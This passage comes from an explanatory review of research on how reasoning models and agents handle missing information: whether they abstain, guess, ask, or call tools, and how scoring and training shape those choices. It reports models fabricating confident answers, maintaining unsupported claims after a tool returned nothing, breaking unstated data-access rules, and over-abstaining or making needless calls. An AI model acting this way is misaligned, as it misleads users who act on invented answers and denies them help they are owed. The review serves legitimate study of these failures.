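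| Model | Correct abstention | Hallucinated answer | Cognitive fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 27.8 | 55.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 25.0 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 16.6 | 36.3 |

All three models failed more often by never finishing (fixation) than by inventing an answer. Fixation wastes time and money, but it doesn't give the user an invented answer to act on. It also suggests that missing information affects the model's reasoning even if the output never mentions the gap. On UMWP, R1-Distill-Llama-8B used about 1,800 tokens for an incomplete problem and 600 for a complete one.

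To test whether the models that failed had detected that the problems were unanswerable, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed traces at the word "wait" or at a paragraph break and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the fixated traces, the model could reply "I don't know" at one of these points. The researchers recognised that a single "I don't know" might be chance, since a long trace offers many such points, so they also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. A high share of the explanations were correct. But this request reveals that the problem has no answer, so the correct explanations show that the models can locate a gap once told there is one, which is easier than noticing it.

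They also trained probes to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using the model's activations during the reasoning trace. They trained the probes on 2,000 matched pairs of problems, a better basis than the unrelated questions in SelfAware. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80 percent for most of the models by the end, compared with 50 percent for chance. However, the activations come from the model's own writing, so if the model has already written that the operation is undefined, the probe may be detecting that sentence and not a separate, unspoken recognition.

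Liu and colleagues conclude that models "internally" realise a question is unanswerable but fail to act on it. However, many of the failing models were probably undecided. When Liu's team interrupted failed traces, the models were less likely to say "I don't know" than in traces that ended in a correct abstention, and they were less confident when they did say it.

The proposed remedy works during reasoning and requires no retraining. At the end of each stretch of reasoning, the probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system inserts a warning that information may be missing and an instruction not to guess. It can also end the reasoning early. Correct abstentions rose from 16.9 to 60.9 percent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the five models, and from 54.2 to 78.2 percent for Qwen3-14B, the strongest. Nearly nine in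 ten of these abstentions also included the right reason. Changes in accuracy on complete problems ranged from −2.5 to +0.7 points.

Just before the instruction, R1-Distill-Llama-8B would have said "I don't know" 30.1 percent of the time, and just after it, 78.1 percent. Since the model had done the same reasoning in both cases, the instruction seems to have changed its decision about whether to answer. The instruction may also have helped the model detect the gap, because it hints that something is missing.

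### How often models notice a gap and answer anyway

In May 2026, *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* put numbers on the difference between noticing and abstaining. It defines three rates for a set of incomplete questions:

- The detection rate is the share on which the model recognises, anywhere in its response, that information is missing.
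- The overall abstention rate is the share on which its final answer abstains.
- Abstention at detection is the share of detected gaps on which it abstains.

A language model judged both detection and abstention, and agreed with human annotators on about 96 percent of 300 responses for each. The researchers read 200 abstentions, and every one mentioned the gap. Abstentions are therefore a subset of detections, so abstention at detection is the overall abstention rate divided by the detection rate.

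DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had a detection rate of 45.3 percent and an overall abstention rate of 18.6 percent. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the rates were 52.9 and 21.1 percent. The table shows these rates as counts per 1,000 incomplete questions.

| Outcome | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the gap and abstains | 186 | 211 |
| Notices the gap and answers | 267 | 318 |
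| Doesn't notice the gap and answers | 547 | 471 |

The DeepSeek model abstained on 186 of the 453 questions where it detected a gap (41 percent), and Qwen3 abstained on 211 of 529 (40 percent). Both models answered the rest, about three in five.

Most of the unsupported answers never mentioned that anything was missing (bottom row). This was true of 547 of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's 814 unsupported answers, or 67 percent, and of 60 percent of Qwen3's. Even if both models had abstained every time they noticed a gap, they would have abstained on only about half of the questions. Failure to detect the gap therefore causes more of the failures than failure to act on it, though the paper's emphasis on turning detection into abstention is reasonable.

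Under the annotators' guidelines, a response that assumes an unstated condition isn't an abstention, so even a reply that openly states its assumption would count in the middle row as noticing and answering. The paper doesn't report how many responses were this open. It also gives no detection rate for complete questions, so the rates may include some of the habitual doubt that Kirichenko and colleagues found in s1.1.

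*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap* reports overall abstention rates of 18.6 to 41.4 percent for the closed and open models it calls frontier, along with high accuracy on complete questions. The lowest rate matches that of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model from January 2025, so the range is weak evidence about the strongest models of May 2026 and even weaker evidence about later ones.

### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

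A model with low confidence in an answer still has to either give it or abstain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) studies this choice with a two-stage experiment modelled on research with rodents and primates. In the first stage, a language model answers a question and rates its confidence, without being told that it can later withdraw the answer. In the second stage, the model receives its answer and any reasoning it wrote. It then either commits to the answer, which goes to a fictitious user, or replaces it with "I don't know".

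Kumaran tested four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, and four with it, including Kimi K2 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. For each, he measured how well stated confidence separated answers the model kept from those it withdrew, and how well it separated correct answers from wrong ones. Averaged across all the tests, the AUROC was 0.16 higher for the decision to keep or withdraw an answer than for correctness. The difference was about the same with and without reasoning. The probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer, by contrast, predicted the decision and correctness about equally well.

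Some of this difference could arise simply because a model applies a cutoff to its own ratings. If it withdraws every answer it rates below 70, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, even if they are a poor guide to whether the answers are right. To rule this out, Kumaran took the models without reasoning and removed from their stated confidence everything the answer probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Stated confidence therefore includes something like a readiness to keep an answer, separate from the evidence for it.

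That readiness is present in Gemma 4 31B just after it answers, before any mention of abstaining. A probe applied at that point predicted the model's later decision to commit or abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached about 0.66. When Kumaran pushed the model's activations along a direction associated with stated confidence, its decisions shifted. He attributes both the written confidence rating and the decision to the same internal state, and doesn't claim that the rating causes the decision.

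Every question in this experiment had an answer, so it concerns gaps in a model's knowledge rather than missing evidence. It still shows that the decision to answer can vary separately from the grounds for answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) similarly describes abstention in GPT-4o as a process in which the model forms a level of confidence and then compares it with a threshold. On this account, a model could notice a missing weight, become less confident, and still be confident enough to answer.

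This threshold seems to differ greatly between models. In the May 2026 study, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking answered nearly every complete question, including those they got wrong. By contrast, *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B the option to abstain after it had given the same answer twice. It abstained on 94 percent of the questions it had got wrong, but also on 62 percent of those it had got right. The explicit option probably explains some of the difference, as it did in the logic problems that included "Unknown" as an answer choice.

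### Why models answer anyway

Pressure to finish may explain some unsupported answers, but not the general pattern. If a model answers because it is running out of reasoning budget, a larger budget should lead to more abstentions, but in s1.1 it led to the same number or fewer. The models that Liu and colleagues tested could stop at any point, and three of them ran to the limit on 36 to 55 percent of the unanswerable problems. Ending the reasoning early without the added instruction turned some of the fixated traces into invented answers and others into abstentions.

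Another possibility is that the model makes an assumption and then loses track of it. This is plausible in a trace of several thousand tokens, where "suppose she weighs 20 kg" may be far from the final answer, but none of these studies follows an assumption through a trace. The rising accuracy of Liu and colleagues' probes doesn't show that the model keeps track of the gap to the end, because the probe's estimate at each point is an average over everything the model has written so far. A gap that the model noticed early and then lost track of would still raise the average at the end. A more direct test would insert a clearly marked assumption near the start of a trace and check whether the model still labels it an assumption in its answer.

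A case in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap* suggests that models often don't notice the gap in the first place, though it is only a single example. The model was asked for the probability that three points are all closer to each other than the radius of a circle, but wasn't told how the points were chosen. Before any further training, it assumed the usual set-up in maths contests and began to calculate. Only 8.3 percent of the tokens it wrote had an entropy above 1 nat, roughly that of a choice among three equally likely words. It evidently supplied the missing conditions without much hesitation, as models did with unstated accounting standards.

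A learned preference for definite answers best explains why models that notice a gap still answer. Liu and colleagues explicitly allowed models to say "I don't know", but R1-Distill-Llama-8B did so on only 17 percent of unanswerable problems. The preference can also change while detection changes little. In the May 2026 study, an instruction to check for missing information first raised how often R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained when it detected a gap from 41 to 93 percent, while its detection rate rose only from 45 to 57 percent. A model that had lost track of the gaps would be unlikely to respond so strongly to one instruction.

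The preference for answering probably comes from training. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) points out that reasoning models usually learn from complete questions with answers that a program can check, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention fell after a training stage of this kind. But for most of the unsupported answers in the May 2026 figures, the model never noticed the gap, so a preference for answering can't explain them.

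### Is reasoning itself the cause?

The main evidence that reasoning itself reduces abstention is the budget experiment, which varies how long the model thinks without changing its training. Longer reasoning reduced abstention on UMWP but made little difference on the grade-school problems. The models had also already been trained to reason in a particular way. If that training taught them to keep working towards a number, longer reasoning would give them more chances to find one.

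Reasoning models also differ widely in how often they abstain. Qwen3-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B are the same size and both reason at length, but on the unanswerable problems in Liu and colleagues' study, Qwen3 abstained 54.2 percent of the time and R1-Distill 37.0 percent. On UMWP, the rates were 82.3 and 49.7 percent. Reasoning alone can't explain differences this large. A model can also learn to abstain more often while still reasoning at length. Further training on incomplete questions raised R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's overall abstention rate from 18.6 to 52.7 percent, and its responses still averaged nearly 1,800 tokens.

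The effect of thinking also depends on the task and the prompt. Thinking made Qwen models abstain more on the still frames, where the prompt stated what the images had to establish, but less on the physics videos, where the prompt included no such statement.

Reasoning therefore seems to make models better at whatever their training and instructions direct them to do. A longer trace helps a model find a way around the gap when the goal is a final number, and helps it check the evidence when that is the goal. The 24 percent drop is good evidence about how developers trained two reasoning models in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about reasoning in general. A cleaner comparison would test one current model with and without reasoning on matched complete and incomplete questions, and report detection, abstention and over-abstention for each mode.

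## Asking or looking up instead of abstaining

If a model is asked for a dog's drug dose but isn't told the dog's weight, it can ask the owner to weigh the dog, or check the vet's records if it has access to them, instead of guessing or declining to answer. Asking and checking also withhold the dose at first, but they can lead to an answer that the evidence supports.

### When a fact is worth seeking

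A missing fact is worth seeking if it could change the answer and the expected gain exceeds the cost of obtaining it. *Value of Information* (2026) states this as a formula for a model that can question its user:

net value of a question = E[*V* after the reply] − *V* now − *c*

*V* is the expected payoff of the best action given the available evidence, E is the average over the possible replies, and *c* is the penalty for asking. The model asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a positive net value.

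Suppose the dog is equally likely to weigh 10, 20, 30 or 40 kg. A right dose earns 10 points, a wrong dose loses 30, giving no dose scores 0, and asking a question loses 1.

| Option | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Assume 20 kg | 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 30 = −20 |
| Abstain | 0 |
| Ask for the weight | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Without the weight, the best action is to abstain, which has a value of 0, so asking has a net value of 10 − 0 − 1 = 9. If the owner has only an even chance of knowing the weight, asking still has a net value of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

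When a guess is good enough to beat abstaining, the rule becomes simpler. If the guess is right with probability *p*, a right answer gains *g* and a wrong one loses *l*, then asking pays when

(1 − *p*) × (*g* + *l*) > *c*.

If 20 kg is 99 percent likely given last week's record, the left side is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4. This is less than the penalty of 1 for asking, so asking isn't worthwhile. The 75 percent threshold in the block-building game follows from the same formula.

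*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a question has no value if every reply leads to the same action. For example, knowing the dog's weight wouldn't change the answer for an owner who asks whether 1,000 mg would exceed the prescription. The most informative question isn't always the most valuable. If the dog's coat could be any of 20 colours, asking about it would remove more uncertainty than asking which of four weights is right, but it wouldn't help with the dose. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares two versions of a system. One asks only when the value of asking exceeds the value of acting, and the other looks for the most informative question.

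The rule's weak point is its reliance on *p*. Wagner found that models' confidence is a poor indicator of whether a question has an answer, and a model that follows the rule won't ask if it wrongly estimates *p* at 0.99.

### A check that the model didn't make

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) tested whether models look up a missing fact when it is clearly labelled as missing and a lookup is clearly available. Each prompt had a table of five candidates and a rule for which ones qualified. In one type of task, a candidate qualified only if every listed field was YES, and one field for one candidate read NOT_SUPPLIED. The instructions defined this as unknown, not false, and forbade assumptions. They also gave the field's exact location and authorised one tool call to reveal it. The model had to finish by naming the only qualifying candidate as "established" or by replying "not established".

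Suppose one candidate clearly qualifies and a second has YES in every field except one, whose value is hidden. If the hidden value is NO, only the first candidate qualifies, and naming them is correct. If it is YES, both qualify, and the correct reply is "not established". Bronder tested each table with both hidden values. The prompt was the same in both cases, so a model that named the first candidate without checking was right in one case and wrong in the other.

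A program can detect an unsupported answer without knowing the hidden value. It tries each permitted value in the empty field and works out the correct answer for each one. If the answers differ, the visible evidence is insufficient and any "established" claim is unsupported, even if it happens to be correct.

Bronder ran two open models twice on each of 256 tables. Qwen3-32B called the tool in 469 of its 512 responses and ran out of space in four. It gave a final answer without calling the tool in the other 39, and 33 of those answers were unsupported claims. Gemma 4 31B called the tool in all 512 of its responses.

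In one reasoning trace, Qwen identified the missing field as one that could decide whether a second candidate qualified, but then excluded the candidate because the field couldn't be confirmed as YES. It treated a blank as a "no", which contradicted the prompt. Chance also played a part, because 29 of the 31 tables that produced an unsupported claim did so in only one of their two runs.

Bronder then went back to the point where Qwen had made each of the 33 claims and continued the conversation as though the tool had been called. The tool's response had three versions that differed by one character.

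| Tool response | Claim withdrawn | Claim kept |
|---|---|---|
| A value that undermines the claim | 33 | 0 |
| A value that supports the claim | 0 | 33 |
| No value | 0 | 33 |

Qwen used the evidence correctly every time, so its failure was in not seeking it. The bottom row is more worrying because Qwen still maintained that the answer was established right after the tool reported that it had no value to return. Giving Qwen another turn to reconsider made no difference without new evidence. The characters changed meaning from table to table, so Qwen can't have been following a fixed rule such as "withdraw the claim after seeing an A".

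In a separate experiment, the program made the call itself whenever it detected an unsupported claim. Qwen made 21 such claims in 64 cases with a missing value; 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. Before the extra calls, 54 of its 64 answers were correct, but only 43 were supported. The 21 calls corrected all 10 errors and provided evidence for the 11 lucky answers, which stayed the same. This works out to 2.1 calls per corrected error, so the procedure is worthwhile whenever avoiding an error is worth more than about two calls.

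The procedure depends on the tables because it needs a labelled gap and a list of the values that could fill it. An owner's message about a dog has neither. The frequency of the failure is also uncertain, since Qwen made unsupported claims in 33 percent of responses in this experiment and 6 percent in the larger one. Gemma's perfect record is hard to interpret because every table it was given had a missing value, so a model that always calls the tool would get the same score. Bronder acknowledges this, and acknowledges that the study doesn't measure how often the automatic rule would make needless calls in ordinary use.

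### Choosing the right question

The tool in that study needed only a location, which the prompt already supplied. Usually the model also has to work out which fact is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that become solvable once the model learns the value of one variable. In its simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to find how many she has now. It can ask how many she had, ask how many she ate, or say that no question is needed. Only asking how many she had helps, because the problem already states how many she ate.

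The benchmark has grade-school maths problems, written in words and as equations, logic puzzles about the traits of a person called Alice, and planning problems that show only part of an arrangement of blocks. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each of four models chose a correct question when given neither worked examples nor an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Maths in words | Equations | Logic | Planning |
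|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3 | 98.0 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7 | 96.7 | 37.4 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3 | 94.7 | 30.1 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 96.7 | 27.4 | 24.5 |

The maths problems average three or four variables, compared with 38 in the logic puzzles and 46 in the planning problems, so part of the difference comes from the length of the list.

Li and colleagues separated asking from solving by keeping only the problems that a model could solve once the missing fact was restored. Gemini's planning score rose only from 47.3 to 53.8 percent, so it chose a wrong question for nearly half of the planning problems that remained.

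Scores on the logic puzzles barely changed, but that result is weaker than it looks because lucky guesses could keep a puzzle in the set. A puzzle stayed in if the model solved at least one of its complete versions, and the answer is always true or false. With three versions, random guessing would get at least one right 87.5 percent of the time. Even for Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, 1,101 of the 1,150 puzzles stayed in.

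The models also rarely flagged planning problems as incomplete. About 42 percent of the problems in a mixed set were incomplete, but Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o chose "not sure" for 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the set. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Asking a patient

Medicine is a harder test because the doctor doesn't get a list of questions to choose from. In *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), a model plays the doctor and starts with only a patient's age, sex and main complaint. It can question a simulated patient, which answers from a full record, before it chooses a diagnosis or treatment from a list.

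Giving Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models the option to ask questions lowered their accuracy by an average of 11.3 percent relative to answering at once with the same initial facts. The effect varied, and Llama 3 70B did slightly better on one set of skin cases when it could ask questions. GPT-3.5's results on general medical questions were typical.

| What GPT-3.5 had | Correct |
|---|---|
| Initial facts, no questions allowed | 45.6% |
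| Initial facts, option to ask | 42.2% |
| Initial facts, option to ask, best method for deciding when | 50.2% |
| Full record from the start | 55.8% |

In most cases the models asked nothing. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked about things that weren't in the record. Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions from GPT-3.5's conversations and rewrote the rest as an ordinary paragraph. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points, which made it 2.3 points higher than when the model answered immediately. The model had obtained useful facts by asking questions, but had trouble using them in a conversation format.

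In the best method, the model took a separate step before each turn to write out its reasons and rate its confidence on a five-point scale. In one case, it wrote that the patient hadn't mentioned any history of liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin and dark urine. Writing out reasons improved the model's questions more than its decisions about when to ask.

Models in 2026 are still less accurate when they have to gather the evidence themselves. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a one-sentence referral for one of 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, then lets it question a simulated patient and order tests, up to a total of 50 steps. Every model was less accurate this way than when it was given the full case, and the models that asked more targeted questions lost less accuracy. Some of the loss has other causes. A published case report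 contains the findings that its authors thought important, so a model that reads it benefits from their selection. The cases also go back to 1992, and a model may recognise one more easily from the full text than from a single sentence.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three recent models 50 synthetic patients with 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the evidence revealed. The models could diagnose, ask for one more item of evidence or refer the patient to a clinician, and at least two of them disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B asked most often. It made a diagnosis 67.6 percent of the time after receiving the item it chose and 57.1 percent of the time after receiving a random item, though the difference could be due to chance. It was even less clear whether choosing the item made the diagnosis more likely to be correct.

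### Agents that carry on

Guessing instead of asking does more harm in a long task, because later steps build on the guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through its work, and Claude asked its first halfway through.

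*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 versions, on 48 tasks with different information removed. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing each run that asked a question with the same system's results on the complete version of the task. A run counted as a success if it finished the task and broke none of the original rules.

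| Missing information | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.5% | n/a |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Necessary context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A restriction | 77.5% | 0% | 3.2% |

Answers would help most when the goal is missing, because the agent can't easily proceed without it. When agents weren't told about a restriction, they finished the task as often as usual but broke the rule every time, and they asked too rarely for answers to make much difference. It is harsh to fail an agent for breaking a rule it wasn't told, though some of these rules concerned access to protected information, and a careful assistant might ask before opening it.

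How often an agent asks questions also depends on its harness, the program that manages its context and tools. Agents asked questions in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs in three harnesses and in 26.6 percent of runs in a fourth. The differences between harnesses were larger than those between models.

### Needless questions and calls

Asking more often isn't always better. After Yang and Wu had revealed all the evidence about a patient, Qwen still asked for more in 50 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2 percent for GPT 5.6 Terra. Some of Qwen's requests were reasonable, because the models weren't told that no evidence remained and a diagnosis can be uncertain even with complete evidence, but none of them could have produced new information.

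Models also call tools that can't help. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tested models with only tools that were irrelevant to the question. Leading models called one 19.8 percent of the time, and the rate for open models reached 37.5 percent.

Adding a tool can make a model answer fewer questions, even when it doesn't use the tool. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer unaided, then added a related but unnecessary tool. The share of questions answered fell from 98.2 to 63.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, but it called the tool in only 7.8 percent of trials, so in at least 68.8 percent it neither answered nor looked anything up. A developer who adds a search tool to reduce guessing could accidentally cause this kind of over-abstention.

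*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompting models to make fewer tool calls suppressed necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. Probes on six models' activations predicted whether a call was needed with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, and a method based on the probes cut calls by 38 percent with a 1.7 percent loss of accuracy.

### Stating an assumption and proceeding

If the model states an assumption and answers, instead of asking a question first, the user has to send another message only when the assumption is wrong. For example, if the owner of an adult Labrador asks which bed to buy, the model can reply, "Assuming she weighs about 30 kg, get a large one." An owner whose dog is smaller can say so, and other owners already have their answer.

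The danger is that the user overlooks the assumption. Let *p* be the probability that it is right, *m* the chance that the user acts on a wrong one without noticing, *L* the resulting harm and *c* the cost of a message. Stating the assumption is better than asking when

(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *m*) × *c* + *m* × *L*] < *c*.

For the bed, suppose *p* is 0.8, *m* is 0.1, *c* is 1 and the loss from returning the wrong bed is 20. The left side is 0.2 × (0.9 + 2) = 0.58, so the model should state its assumption and recommend a bed. For the steroid, suppose *p* is 0.25 and the loss from a wrong dose is 1,000. The left side is 0.75 × (0.9 + 100), or about 76, so the model should ask. It can include the dosing rule in the same message: "She needs 5 mg for each kilogram. How much does she weigh?"

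For agents, *m* depends on whether anyone reads the assumption before the agent acts on it. An agent that drafts a prescription for a vet to approve can assume the animal's weight if it states the assumption beside the dose. If the agent sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy, a note in its log won't prevent a wrong dose, so it should ask for the weight first.

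## How training encourages guessing or abstention

Whether a model asks, abstains or guesses depends partly on which replies its developers rewarded. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A guess with one chance in four of being right, for example, averages 0.25 points.

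In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are encouraged to keep making up confident answers by grading that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. They prove that under this grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, but Kalai and colleagues think "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer with invented details.

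Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" scores 0, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70 percent sure loses 0.2. The one-in-four guess at the dose now loses 2 points.

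Some national exams have long penalized errors in this way. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold, because otherwise no single model can be best for everyone. They also want the penalties added to popular benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test has little influence when nine others reward guessing. In the *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they make the same case and call tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

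### From a score to a habit

A scoring rule can shape a model indirectly, when developers keep the version with the best benchmark results. In reinforcement learning, it changes the model directly. The model writes several responses to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A common algorithm for this, GRPO, compares each response's reward *r* with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of its group:

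advantage = (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, guessing right once, guessing wrong five times and abstaining twice.

| Response | Number | Advantage if errors score 0 | Advantage if errors score −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right by luck | 1 | +2.65 | +1.68 |
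| Wrong | 5 | −0.38 | −0.76 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | −0.38 | +1.07 |

Training discourages abstentions exactly as much as errors when there is no penalty for wrong answers, but encourages abstentions when the penalty is 3. The lucky guess still gets the largest boost, but the six guesses average −0.36, so guessing on questions like this becomes less common over many rounds.

### Forgotten facts and missing evidence

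Kalai and colleagues write mainly about gaps in a model's memory, such as Kalai's own birthday. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. They argue that such errors begin before anybody grades the model. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

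"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explicitly excludes some cases of missing evidence. Its definition of an error uses only the prompt and the response, so it doesn't cover cases where a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. The prednisone question is another such case, because whether "100 mg" is wrong depends on details about the dog that the prompt leaves out.

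The scoring argument extends to missing evidence when the grader has an answer to compare with. If someone deletes the dog's weight from a test question but keeps "100 mg" as the reference answer, a model that guesses 20 kg scores a point and one that abstains doesn't. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing conclusive, a test that counts only right answers still rewards guessing. But if the test maker labels the question unanswerable and gives a point for abstaining, the incentive reverses.

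Training sets often contain no incomplete questions. The model is then never rewarded for guessing a missing weight, but it learns to give a number on questions where a number is right and does the same when information is missing. Penalizing errors on complete questions may not break this habit, because the penalty teaches the model to abstain when its confidence is low, and Wagner found that confidence is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer. To teach a model to abstain when evidence is missing, adding incomplete questions to the training set is probably more important than changing the penalty.

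In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes his work with Kalai as "entirely theoretical". To see what training does in practice, researchers have to test a model between stages.

### Abstention after each stage of training

Kirichenko and colleagues did this with Tülu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The model starts from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and has the usual three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example replies, preference optimization on raters' choices, and reinforcement learning on maths problems and instructions, where a program can check the responses.

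Abstention recall tended to rise during the first two stages for most kinds of unanswerable question, but for questions with missing context it dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning and stayed below the base model's. The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, lowered abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results for the 70B models.

They suggest that supervised fine-tuning was harmful because the open datasets contain few prompts with missing context. They also suggest that, in the last stage, a clear-cut reward for correct answers had too much influence on how the model treats uncertain questions. They didn't test either hypothesis by retraining the model on different data or with a different reward.

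Only the explanation for the last stage fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't score the model's answers. It makes the model more likely to write what the examples contain, so if every example with a context also has an answer, the model learns to answer. The sharp drop on incomplete contexts therefore came before any reward for being right, and a better scoring rule in the last stage wouldn't have prevented it.

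Tülu 3 abstained more on most kinds of question after preference optimization. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a common explanation for guessing, arguing that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones and that models trained on their preferences learn to sound confident. If this effect were strong everywhere, Tülu 3 should have abstained less. This result comes from only one set of preference data, though, so it doesn't rule out the effect in other models.

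The comparison with the base model is slightly unreliable, because a base model hasn't learned to reply to questions and a judge could mistake rambling text for abstention. The drop in the last stage doesn't have this problem. It also agrees with Tsvilodub and colleagues' comparison of six model families that each have an instruction-tuned and a reasoning version. Taken together, the instruction-tuned versions did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the reasoning versions did worse.

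### Giving points for abstaining

The obvious remedy is to include incomplete questions in reinforcement learning and reward the model for abstaining on them. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, the May 2026 study that measured how often models notice that information is missing but answer anyway, tested this on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The training questions were mainly maths problems, some with a premise removed.

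| Question | Abstains | Answers correctly | Answers incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 1 | n/a | 0 |
| Complete | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This reward still favours answering when the model is unsure whether anything is missing. Let *q* be the probability that the question is complete, and *r* the chance of answering it correctly if it is. Answering earns *q* × *r* on average, and abstaining earns (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*. Abstaining is better only when

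*q* < 1/(2 + *r*).

For a model that solves 90 percent of complete problems, the limit is 0.34, so abstaining raises its expected reward only when it is at least about 66 percent sure that something is missing. If it is only 60 percent sure, it should answer. On hard but complete problems, the reward encourages guessing even more than ordinary accuracy grading does, because a wrong answer scores one point higher than an abstention.

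Training roughly tripled the overall abstention rate on incomplete questions, to 63.6 percent for Qwen3 and 52.7 percent for R1-Distill. After detecting a gap, the trained Qwen3 abstained 92 percent of the time and the trained R1-Distill 81 percent, up from about 40 percent for both. Most of the remaining unsupported answers came when the model had not detected the gap. Of every 100 incomplete questions, Qwen3 answered about 31 without detecting the gap and 6 after detecting it, while R1-Distill answered 35 and 12, respectively.

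Changing the prompt takes much less work than training and did as well or slightly better. When told to check for missing information first, the untrained models abstained on 65.8 and 52.7 percent of the same questions.

### A verdict before the solution

The study's own method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it starts to solve it. The model must begin its reasoning with a short block in which it lists what the question provides, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and gives a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and explain why it can't answer.

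The researchers first fine-tuned the models on 1,091 examples of this format, written by GPT-5.2. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that adds up four parts:

- **Format:** 1 point if the block is well formed and the reasoning stops or continues as the verdict requires.
- **Consistency:** 1 point if the final reply matches the verdict.
- **Task:** the points in the table above, but only if the response earned both of the other points.
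- **Length:** up to 0.1 points either way, for failures only. It favours shorter responses among those that answered an incomplete question, and longer ones among those that failed a complete question.

If the dog's weight is missing, a response that calls the question unanswerable and abstains earns 3 points. One that calls it answerable and gives a dose earns about 2, and one that calls it unanswerable but gives a dose anyway earns about 1. The simpler reward gave both unsupported answers 0, so it could not discourage ignoring a known gap more than overlooking it.

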